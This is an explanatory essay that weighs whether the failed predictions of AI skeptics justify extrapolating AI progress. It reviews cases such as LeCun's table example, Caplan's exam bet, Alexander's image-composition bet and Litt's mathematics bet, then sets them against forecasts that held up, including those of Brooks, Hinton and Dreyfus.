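# Do the Failed Predictions of AI Skeptics Justify Extrapolating AI Progress?

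## What is the argument from failed AI skeptics?

The argument from failed AI skeptics is a prediction about AI's future based on the past mistakes of people who doubted it. Skeptics have repeatedly said in public that AI systems would be unable to do a particular thing, and the systems have then done it. People who expect rapid progress conclude that the next such prediction will also be wrong, and some of them that AI will soon match humans at most intellectual work. In this debate, a skeptic is someone who publicly predicts that AI will fail at something or stall, and a booster is someone who publicly predicts fast or far-reaching progress.

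Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) makes the argument bluntly. Year after year, he wrote, skeptics had claimed that "deep learning won't be able to do X" and had quickly been proved wrong. He concluded from a decade of this that "you should never bet against deep learning". Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI. Axios pointed out in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) that this gave him a stake in the answer, and described his view of where current models were heading as a minority one at the time.

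### The terms

Deep learning is a way of making software learn from examples. The program is a network of simple numerical units arranged in many layers. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are millions or billions of internal numbers, until its outputs are close to the right ones. A large language model is such a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Pretraining is the long first stage of its training, mostly on text from the internet. The early disputes were largely about three of OpenAI's large language models, GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023).

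Scaling means improving these models by making them larger and training them with more data and more computation. Aschenbrenner measures it in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, where one OOM is a tenfold increase. In the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimates that the computation behind leading models was growing by about half an OOM a year. Better algorithms added about another half, because each year the same result took roughly a third of the computation it had taken the year before. Together, these made "effective compute" grow about tenfold a year. He estimates that effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and his best guess is that it will rise by another 5, a factor of 100,000, in the following four years, to the end of 2027. He also expects "unhobbling" gains from changes such as letting a model reason step by step or use a computer.

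Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, an AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work, but whether it already exists depends on the exact definition. Aschenbrenner means a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes a well-educated adult as the standard and scores models on the kinds of tests psychologists give people; GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. Google DeepMind compares systems with skilled humans and calls a system "competent AGI" only if it beats the median skilled human. The 2025 update of that scheme still placed AI a level lower, at "emerging", as Benjamin Todd noted in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026). The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), judged that the newest models had met its own, looser definition. Anyone who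 forecasts "AGI by 2027" without specifying a definition can later claim to have been right by choosing one that fits.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Spreading probability over many years is better than naming a single year, which doesn't show how sure the forecaster is. Aschenbrenner used to think it unreasonable to put much of that probability on one decade. He changed his mind by treating the unknown as the number of OOMs AGI will take. Developers are getting through OOMs much faster this decade than they can in later ones, once spending and chip design run into limits. On this view, a large share of the probability falls before the early 2030s, followed by a long, thin tail.

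### The premises

The argument from failed skeptics is inductive: it goes from cases people have observed to one they have not. The premises of an inductive argument can all be true and its conclusion still false. At best they make the conclusion probable. How probable depends on how somebody gathered the cases and on how closely the new case resembles them. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

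1. Skeptics have made many predictions that deep learning would fail at something.
2. Those predictions proved false.
3. The cases that people remember are representative of all the predictions that skeptics made.
4. The next doubt is like the earlier ones in the respects that matter.

Aschenbrenner asserts the first two outright. He leaves the other two unstated, though without them nothing follows about the future.

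The predictions come in two forms. Some claim that AI will never be able to do a particular thing, so they have no deadline. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the example of an object resting on a table that somebody pushes. He said that no text explains that the object moves with the table, so a machine trained on text would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year GPT-4 was answering questions of this sort, and LeCun's remark is now first on Aschenbrenner's list of failures.

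In *AI Bet!* (2023), the economist Bryan Caplan made an unusually careful prediction with a deadline. After ChatGPT got a D on a labor economics midterm, he bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher on AI trends, $500 that no AI would do well on such exams by January 30, 2029. Barnett would win if an AI he chose got an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms, with one attempt at each and Caplan grading as he would for students. Another economist would rule on any complaint that an exam was unfair. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. Caplan then gave it an exam from a new course, which had no earlier exams the model could have seen. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023) reports that it earned the top score in the class.

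A prediction that AI will never do something can be proven false but not true, unlike a prediction that it won't do so by a certain date. Any list of settled predictions is therefore biased against the skeptics.

Aschenbrenner's list also includes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who pointed out faults in GPT-2 and GPT-3 that each model's successor overcame. Aschenbrenner also cites people who were not skeptics. In 2021 Hendrycks and others released MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, on which the best models scored about 5%. They wrote that strong results would be impractical to reach through larger models alone and would probably require new algorithms. By mid-2022 the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was above 90%. This is good evidence that informed people underestimated the pace of progress, but weaker evidence about skeptics as a group, since the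 people who made the test were hoping to see progress on it.

The remembered cases can be genuine without being representative. Aschenbrenner picked LeCun, Marcus and Caplan because they had been wrong. That is a fair way to illustrate a claim, but it doesn't show how often skeptics are wrong. Estimating that would also require the predictions that nobody quotes any more, including any that came true.

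Well before Aschenbrenner wrote, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the premise that new doubts about AI resemble the old ones. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* the two computer scientists grant that deep learning researchers "have a history of proving skeptics wrong". They think this history misled the researchers, who had spent decades disproving claims about what neural networks could not do and came to treat every new objection as another uninformed outsider's mistake. But the old objections concerned technical barriers in tasks with a clear right answer, such as recognizing an object or winning at Go. In their view, predicting who will commit a crime or do well in a job is a different kind of problem, and so is getting a system to work reliably in a hospital, where one failure can be catastrophic. Their objection does not dispute the first two premises,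 but denies that success on the old problems carries over to the new ones. It is strongest against claims about professions and institutions, and much weaker against a forecast about the next mathematics test.

Induction can also support skepticism about AI. Caplan said he made the bet because at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, so AI probably would too. This argument from failed boosters has the same structure as Aschenbrenner's argument and the same two weaknesses, but it uses a different reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. Caplan's class was hyped technologies, and Aschenbrenner's was doubts about deep learning. A reader of Caplan's post replied that anyone who follows the 95% rule will be right nearly every time but will miss every technology that matters. The early exam results went against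 Caplan, but one result is not enough to establish which class was the better choice.

### Three conclusions

People draw at least three different conclusions from the record, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

The weakest conclusion is that confident claims of the form "AI cannot do this" deserve distrust. Distrust here means asking for the reasons behind the claim, which does no harm to a skeptic who has good ones. This conclusion requires only that well-informed people confidently made a fair number of such claims and that a good share of them failed. The remembered failures need not be exactly typical, but they must be more than a tiny fraction of all such claims. If skeptics had made a thousand confident claims and five had failed, their confidence would look well earned. A new claim also need not closely resemble the old ones to deserve distrust.

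A stronger conclusion is that AI will overcome the next obstacle skeptics name, which requires all four premises to hold in close to their strongest form. Aschenbrenner relies on this conclusion to address a problem his trendlines can't settle, the shortage of training text he calls the data wall. By his account, Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large public archive of the web held perhaps 30 trillion after duplicates were removed. Repeating the same text helps for a while and then hardly at all. He wrote that progress would plateau without something new, but his "base case" was that the labs would solve the problem, because deep learning had "crash[ed] through every supposed wall" in the past decade.

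His forecast relied partly on the argument from failed skeptics, but he also gave reasons that concerned the obstacle itself. He pointed out that people learn from a hard textbook by stopping to think and trying problems, which models of the time did not do, and that the Go program AlphaGo had passed human level by playing against itself. A reader can check these reasons without knowing how earlier skeptics fared. In this case they were also a better basis for the forecast than the skeptics' record, since the labs' later gains came in good part from training models on problems they could attempt and check.

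The strongest conclusion is that AI will reach human level by a given date. The four premises don't establish this without two further assumptions: that skeptics have named every obstacle, and that the remaining ones will be overcome in time. The second assumption is demanding even if each obstacle is likely to be overcome. Suppose five remain, each with a 90% chance of being overcome in time. If the chances are independent, the probability of overcoming all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. The chances are probably not independent, since one advance may remove several obstacles, and that would raise the figure. An unforeseen obstacle would lower it.

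Skeptics' failed predictions can't be used to date advances that haven't happened yet, so a forecast of how fast AI will progress needs another basis. Aschenbrenner's is a count of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of computation. His calculation would be the same if nobody had ever doubted deep learning. Its weak point is the step from an amount of computation to a level of ability. He makes that step with a comparison he calls highly imperfect: GPT-2 was like a preschooler and GPT-4 like a smart high-schooler, so another jump of the same size should lead to something like an expert. He also hedges more than his slogan suggests. He says that the error bars are large, that there is "a very real chance things stall out", and that it "remains to be seen" whether the people who trusted the trendlines are right about the next few years.

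### A modest version

In his essay *We may be surprised again*, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár gives a version of the argument that stays close to the weakest conclusion. He had at first dismissed pretrained language models on theoretical grounds, because a model can become very good at predicting text without any guarantee that it will be good at the tasks people care about.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, including Huszár, make this sort of worry precise in *Position* (2024). Their central observation is that success at prediction does not determine how a language model behaves. Training rewards a model for bringing its probabilities close to those of real text, and the usual measure of the remaining gap, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, weights each text by how often it occurs. If a prompt makes up one billionth of the data and a model's answers to it are badly off, by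 10 units on this measure, the error adds 10 × 0.000000001, or one hundred-millionth of a unit, to the total, which no test of average prediction would reveal. Two models can therefore score the same while one answers such a prompt sensibly and the other produces nonsense, and the rare prompt may be exactly what a user wants to type.

The mathematics is right, and pretrained models turned out to be useful anyway. The theory showed only that the training objective did not guarantee success, which a doubter can easily mistake for showing that success was unlikely. Theorists had been through something similar before. Older statistical reasoning implied that networks with enough parameters to fit their training data exactly would do badly on new data. They often did well, and explaining why became a research field. That history is a reason to be less confident in the next theoretical claim that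 something cannot work, at least when the claim rests on the lack of a guarantee.

Huszár's evidence has an advantage over Aschenbrenner's footnote because he knows firsthand what his reasons were and where they failed. But he is only one person, so his case is little evidence of how often skeptics in general are wrong. It also doesn't give a date for any development in AI.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine-learning systems, is similarly open to both fast and slow progress in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). He would not be surprised if models surpassed human experts within five years, or if they had only become cheaper and somewhat better by then, with no upheaval. He expects something in between and thinks it would be a mistake to rule out either outcome. Someone who holds this view can accept every failed prediction on Aschenbrenner's list without naming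 a date.

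## Which predictions by AI skeptics clearly failed?

A prediction has clearly failed when both sides can agree on what would disprove it and roughly when that happened. Many famous skeptical statements don't meet this standard. For example, Marcus worded his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* so loosely that people still argue over whether he was right. Eight other cases, from 2020 to 2025, are specific enough to check at least partly.

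### Questions that stumped GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of sentences for GPT-2 to complete. When one described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It completed "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". Marcus saw GPT-2 as an experiment in whether a machine could learn language from text with almost nothing built in. He wrote that the experiment had so far failed and that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches".

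This claim is about one method. Marcus's advice makes little sense unless he expected a larger model to make the same mistakes, though he did not say so outright. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave nine of the prompts to the latest version of GPT-3 and counted five to seven good answers, depending on how strictly one grades (Alexander 2022, *My Bet*). He also tried similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had patched Marcus's examples by hand, and found no sign that it had.

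By then Marcus had a second list, published in August 2020 with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, of examples picked to expose GPT-3's weaknesses. In one, somebody adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that "you can never really trust what it says". Alexander ran six of these examples on the later GPT-3 and gave it 4.5 out of 6. In the example about a table too wide for a doorway, the original's solution was to saw the door in half, while the later version's was to take the legs off the table.

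So most of the faults on each list were gone within about two and a half years at most. Much of the improvement came from size, since GPT-3 had roughly a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. But OpenAI had also trained the later GPT-3 further, using people's ratings of its answers. Alexander's full title credits "AI size" with the improvement, but his test could not separate the effect of size from that of the extra training.

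Marcus replied that the models were now more likely to answer any given example correctly but still had no real grasp of the world. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Alexander had already granted that fixing particular faults proves little about intelligence. A programmer could repair an obvious flaw in ELIZA, a primitive chatbot, and a critic could still fairly say that it understood nothing. The narrower idea that these mistakes showed the limit of what the method could do did fail.

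### The object on the table

LeCun's example of the pushed table is a never-claim, a prediction that AI will never be able to do something. GPT-4 disproved it about a year later.

LeCun may well be right that no text explains why the object moves, since few people would bother to write that down. But stories and manuals are full of trays, carts and trucks that carry things along with them, and a model can learn the pattern without reading a sentence that states it. GPT-4 was a larger model trained mainly to predict text, with further training on human ratings, and it needed no special training in reasoning and no outside tools. Its one right answer doesn't settle how much of the physical world a model can learn from text, but LeCun had said that even a "GPT-5000" would fail on this example.

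### A fox wearing lipstick

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, usually drew the things people asked for but mixed up how they fitted together. When Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. It lacked compositionality, the ability to combine parts correctly into a whole. Alexander guessed that a few months of research would mostly fix the problem. A reader called Vitor thought it came from the lack of "an actual internal world model" and wrote that "truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. Vitor also reminded Alexander that he had wrongly predicted language models would have 100 trillion parameters by about 2022.

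They bet $100 on how well the best image generator available on June 1, 2025 would handle five prompts, drawing ten images for each. One prompt asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

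The best-of-ten rule was generous. If the attempts are independent, a program that gets a scene right only one time in five will get it right at least once in ten tries about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Vitor noticed this soon after making the bet but stuck to the terms.

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), Alexander claimed victory after counting three correct scenes from Google's Imagen. The scenes showed robots in place of people because Imagen would not draw humans. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labeling company Surge AI, had his staff grade the pictures. They accepted only one, and Alexander agreed to wait. The graders found the farmer and the cathedral in one picture unconvincing, and thought the red basketball in another was closer to orange.

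Other optimists were early too. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a yes at 90% on *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), with Chen as judge, but the answer was no. When Chen's team tested two newer programs in January 2024, the better one, DALL-E 3, drew two of the five scenes correctly. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen still expected Alexander to win by 2025 but wondered how well the five prompts measured image understanding.

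In late 2024, Alexander scored some pictures from Imagen 3 at three out of five. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post by a user of the forum LessWrong, gave the model four. Nobody graded the pictures independently this time, so the bet ran its full course. Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) reports that on June 1, 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five scenes right at the first attempt, so the generous rule made no difference. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

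Vitor lost the bet outright, but it is harder to settle whether the belief behind it was wrong. 4o still made mistakes when Alexander gave it a longer prompt, which asked for a fox in lipstick holding a basketball and reading a newspaper while a raven sits on its shoulder with a key. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander was on "strong grounds" about the specifics, but disputed that AI had mastered compositionality. Drawing scenes like those in the bet does not seem to be "AI-complete", since 4o drew them while still well short of human-level AI.

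In 4o the language model itself draws the picture. This design differs from DALL-E 2's, so larger models alone did not produce the result. But the problem also did not require an entirely new paradigm beyond language models, as some of Alexander's readers had expected it would.

### An economics midterm

Caplan's forecast failed much sooner. He had expected an AI to get a C on his exams in 2023, a B about three years later, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. GPT-4 got an A within three months of the bet. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 points out of 100, where 60 was enough for an A, and wrote that it would have had the fourth-highest score in the class. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he admitted. He at first suspected that the model had trained on his blog post about the exam, but that is unlikely to explain the result, because he later gave GPT-4 74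 points out of 90 on a new exam.

GPT-4's graded answers were uneven. It scored full marks for identifying what Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued in the course readings, but got 3 out of 10 on whether mechanics' wages rise when a licensing rule reduces their number without improving their work. They do, because supply falls while demand stays the same. An A therefore didn't require applying supply and demand reliably, which is a reason not to infer too much from the grade about how well GPT-4 could do an economist's job.

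Caplan's bet is still open, but his forecast of the pace failed. He did not concede in 2023 because he thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and the deadline is more than two years away. In this case, a better general model was enough to prove the forecast wrong. GPT-4 used no tools, and it answered the true-or-false questions before explaining its answers, so it wasn't working through the problems first.

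### Mathematics

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, made a bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Litt would pay $750 if, by 2030, AI could write number theory papers on its own that he judged as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Otherwise, he would collect $250. The bet made financial sense for Litt only if he was at least 75% sure of winning.

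Litt conceded in early August 2026, less than 18 months later. No AI had yet met the condition, but OpenAI had just announced significant new results on several long-standing problems, and he expected a paper of the required quality very soon. This failure is unusual because Litt conceded before the terms required him to.

Litt's explanation of his mistake is more useful than the result. The models of early 2025 already knew far more mathematics than any person. A person with that much knowledge would have been doing excellent research. The models weren't, so Litt inferred that they lacked certain abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier to acquire than he had thought, and others weren't necessary because the models' superhuman strengths compensated for their absence. He had also imagined that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he says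 is "definitely not true". In August he still described the models' best work as "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

Marcus was more dismissive than Litt. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in a podcast interview that AI-based "world class mathematicians" would probably appear "in the next one year" (transcript in The Singju Post, *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like*, 2025). Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Because Schmidt had given a date, Marcus was in effect making a dated claim too.

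Just over a year later, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that AI had solved "yet another century-old problem", the Jacobian conjecture. In September, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In a survey from late 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect a Millennium-level result until about 2054. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that this was the time to panic.

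Schmidt was right to within a few months if a world-class mathematician is one who settles famous problems. Litt's remark about the sliver counts against him if the term requires doing everything a leading mathematician does. Under either definition, Schmidt's forecast came close enough that Marcus was wrong to dismiss it as a fantasy.

The 2026 results did not come from larger models alone. Schmidt had based his forecast on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), citing OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as an example. Mathematics and programming suit this training because a model can practice on them endlessly without new data from the outside world. It is unclear how much else contributed to the results. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He wrote that the system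 might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or a clever use of artificial training data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no value outside fields where answers can be verified. That is a fair question about future progress, but it doesn't make "pure fantasy" an accurate description of Schmidt's forecast, which was about mathematics.

### The dying company

Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, mostly makes commercial claims, and predicts that the AI business will fail. The engineer Dan Luu checked his record in September 2026 in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, choosing Zitron because he was the most widely cited AI skeptic Luu had seen. As an example of Zitron's reasoning, Luu uses a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue then rose from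 $165 billion in 2024 to $201 billion in 2025, and its operating profit rose from $69 billion to $83 billion. In the first half of 2026, revenue was 30% higher than a year earlier.

Zitron relied partly on an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, although Meta's own figures showed no sustained decline. He also said that companies such as Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow and were pushing AI into everything out of desperation. In 2025, revenue grew 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft. Luu allows that someone could still insist that Meta is dying, since Zitron gave no date.

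Other claims were more specific. In the parts of the review that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, Zitron expected Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, to sell at a fire-sale price, and thought even $10 billion implausible. It sold in 2026 for $60 billion. He also said that the AI bubble would pop "no later than Q2 2026". By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion in July, just after that deadline. That does not look like a collapse, though revenue can't show that investors were paying sensible prices.

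Luu did not try to catalogue statements that were already false when Zitron made them, such as his January 2026 remark that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". Most of the later predictions Luu found were impossible to test or not yet due. The writer Nick Heer, in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, described those that could be judged as "one wrong prediction after another".

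This is one man's record, and Heer thinks other critics of AI are far more accurate and worth listening to. Luu had earlier reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found them generally wrong, so Luu isn't a natural ally of the boosters either. The question of larger models versus new methods barely applies to Meta, which earns its money from advertising. It matters more for Cursor, whose product depends on models that reason through tasks and use tools.

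### Which type failed most clearly

Skeptics of AI's abilities had usually noticed a real fault. GPT-2 could not add one trophy to two, and DALL-E 2 put the lipstick on the wrong face. But they mistakenly concluded that the systems lacked something essential that would be hard to supply. Ordinary improvements often supplied it, or, as Litt found, the systems worked without it. Zitron was different because much of what he said about the present was also wrong.

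Nearly all of these failed predictions also involve something an outsider can check, such as an exam answer, a proof or a sale price. This is partly because a prediction can clearly fail only if someone can check it, so we can learn little from them about how skeptics have done on vaguer questions.

LeCun's claim about what AI models would never do failed most clearly. A single counterexample was enough to refute it, and he had already said that making the model bigger wouldn't help. Predictions with deadlines were easier to judge but narrower. Vitor was wrong about five pictures in 2025, but that doesn't show how well image generators handle harder scenes.

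Claims about a single method are the hardest to judge. Marcus doubted in 2020 that predicting text would be enough, and developers have since added human ratings, reasoning training and tools. The systems that solved famous problems in 2026 show that he badly underestimated where this line of research would lead, but not that a larger GPT-2 would have solved those problems without these additions.

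## Which predictions by AI skeptics held up?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot and once ran MIT's AI laboratory, has the best-documented successful predictions. In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) argued that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after its first working demonstration. He attached years to more than forty forecasts about cars, robots, AI and spaceflight, and promised to grade them every January until 2050.

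Most of Brooks's forecasts take the form "no earlier than" (NET) a given year. "NET 2028" is wrong if the event happens before 2028 and right otherwise, even if it never happens. A forecaster can therefore be wrong only by being too pessimistic, and anyone could get a perfect score by choosing years in the near future. Brooks's score is still informative because other informed people were predicting the opposite. He kept a list of twenty forecasts about self-driving cars that industry executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), none had come true.

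In the same scorecard, he judged that his predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. Like Aschenbrenner, he has a stake in the subject. His current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots, and he is scathing about the humanoid robots other companies are promising.

### Taxis, robots and electric cars

Brooks forecast that driverless taxis would not be running in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. At the start of 2026, Waymo, the market leader, served five. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a post from mid-2026, Brooks expected Waymo to reach ten by the end of the year. He did not expect it to grow fivefold in 2027, so he marked his forecast as correct 18 months early. He had agreed to count cars as driverless even if remote staff can direct them.

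Waymo has since done better than Brooks expected. It reached 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Access was limited in some of them at first, and Waymo announced only in mid-October that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could download the app and ride (*From the road*, 2026). Waymo now needs to grow about 3.6-fold by the end of 2027, instead of fivefold. It grew 2.8-fold in 2026 by September, and growing 2.8-fold again would bring it to about 39 cities. Brooks will probably be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought when he closed the question.

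A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 illustrates why the spread takes so long. Waymo's cars could already treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm, and with so many lights out at once, the requests piled up. Cars blocked intersections while they waited, and Waymo suspended the service. The driving software mostly worked, and the delays came from the remote confirmation process, which had been adequate in smaller outages.

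Two of the robot forecasts also run to 2028. One concerns a robot that can physically help old people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. The other concerns a robot that can carry a package from a van to a house and put it inside the front door. Brooks declared both forecasts correct before the deadline because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either robot. For elder care, he wrote that nobody had a machine that could do even one of the tasks repeatedly. Sidewalk food delivery robots don't count, since one person loads them, another unloads them and a third stands by to take over remotely. Brooks is judging his own forecasts, and the deadline is still a year away, but going from no reliable demonstration to a deployed product in that time would be extraordinarily fast.

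Brooks's forecast about electric cars is the closest to being settled. He said they would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027, and people on Twitter called him a pessimist. The electric share of sales was under 8.5% in 2025, even though it reached a record 10.5% in the third quarter, when buyers hurried to use a federal tax credit before it expired. Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026) reports a share of 5.8% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 6.4% in the third.

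This supports Brooks's general view of technology, but it is weak evidence about AI. Politics also played a part. In Norway, where taxes favor electric cars, they made up 89% of sales in 2024. Brooks (2021) answered a similar objection in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*. He did not accept Covid as an excuse for optimists' missed dates, because his forecasts were precisely that surprises would cause more delay than people allow for.

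### Where Brooks was wrong

His most serious miss is also about taxis. He predicted that no driverless service in a major US city would let passengers choose their pickup and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He has not marked the forecast as wrong, because people still help the cars remotely and the drop-off points are less flexible than a human driver's. A passenger riding with nobody at the wheel would probably say he was wrong.

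Brooks did worse on AI research. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. In January 2021 he marked this as correct, citing an article in *The Economist* about people coming to understand AI's limitations. But the article said that AI had been oversold, not that the era of deep learning was over, and ChatGPT appeared less than two years later. He also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as a success for this prediction. But large language models are a form of deep learning, and in his own 2026 scorecard he describes them as built on the same kind of network with many more layers.

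In 2021, he admitted to having been too pessimistic in only one forecast. He had predicted that venture capitalists would take until at least 2021 to realize that adding deep learning to a product was not enough to make it profitable, but he decided that many had realized this sooner. Given how much money investors have put into deep learning since, he may have conceded too quickly.

Brooks's remarks about particular AI systems, made outside his tables, have held up worst. In the 2021 scorecard he compared GPT-3 to a ouija board and wrote that its rants "will not let it be part of any serious product". That June, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a programming assistant built on a descendant of GPT-3. Brooks also said that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, "does not advance the fields of either AI or ML at all", and complained that nobody could tell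 its good predictions from its bad ones without already knowing the answer. The version DeepMind published in 2021 included a confidence estimate for each part of a structure, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He also doubted that AlphaFold would revolutionize drug discovery without much more work, a more cautious claim that is far harder to refute.

Brooks was too pessimistic about what models could do and, by his own account, too optimistic about several things in the physical world. He expected some city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and now thinks this is in "grave danger" of not happening. He had also hoped that a laboratory robot would be able to deliver a package to the door by now. Because he made both sets of predictions, temperament can't explain the difference between them.

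### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. That September the physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel also predicted, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work.

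Others disagreed at the time. In December 2016, Saurabh Jha and Eric Topol argued in *JAMA* that radiologists would become "information specialists" who managed what the machines produced. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, answered that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't.

The ten years have passed, and radiologists are in short supply. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programs had offered a record 1,208 positions that year and that vacancies were at an all-time high. Average pay was $520,000, up 48% since 2015. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke, according to a 2025 report in *The New York Times*. The clinic was also using more than 250 AI models. In a 2024 survey of European Society of Radiology members, 48% of those who answered used AI in their work, up from 20% in 2018.

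Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was plainly bad. An American radiologist needs about ten years of training after college, so students who took the advice in 2016 would otherwise be starting work about now. His claim about reading images was much closer to the truth. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, mammography screening with AI support found at least as many cancers as the standard method of having two radiologists read each scan, and it cut the reading work by 44%. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

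The gap could exist even if the models were good at radiology. Mousa explains it by pointing out that reading images is only part of the job. In one study she cites, radiologists spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors and supervising scans. Models also tend to do less well in hospitals whose equipment and patients differ from those in their training data. Regulators and insurers are wary of letting models work alone, and faster reading can lead doctors to order more scans.

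The skeptics were also only partly right. Langlotz's reply had no date, and half of it has not happened. Radiologists who avoid AI have had little trouble keeping their jobs because there are so many vacancies.

### Dreyfus and the AI of the 1960s

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, made a much older set of predictions. He wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and developed its argument in a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. In the symbolic AI of the day, programmers represented facts as symbols and wrote explicit rules for manipulating them. Many researchers thought human thinking worked in much the same way.

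Dreyfus looked at four fields: game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In each he found quick early success on simple cases, then stagnation as the cases became more realistic. He thought the method was at fault. People notice what is relevant without checking everything, and they understand an ambiguous sentence from its context. He argued that they do not do this by following rules, so writing more rules would not reproduce these abilities.

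Dreyfus's forecast was good for the methods he was criticizing. In 1966 a US government committee concluded that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and funding collapsed. Companies later put rule-based programs to some commercial uses in narrow fields, but the programs never acquired common sense. In 2014, Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed several famous predictions about AI, including Dreyfus's 1965 paper, which they judged largely right about the approaches of its time. Dreyfus had no training in the field, but he was much more accurate than most of the experts he criticized.

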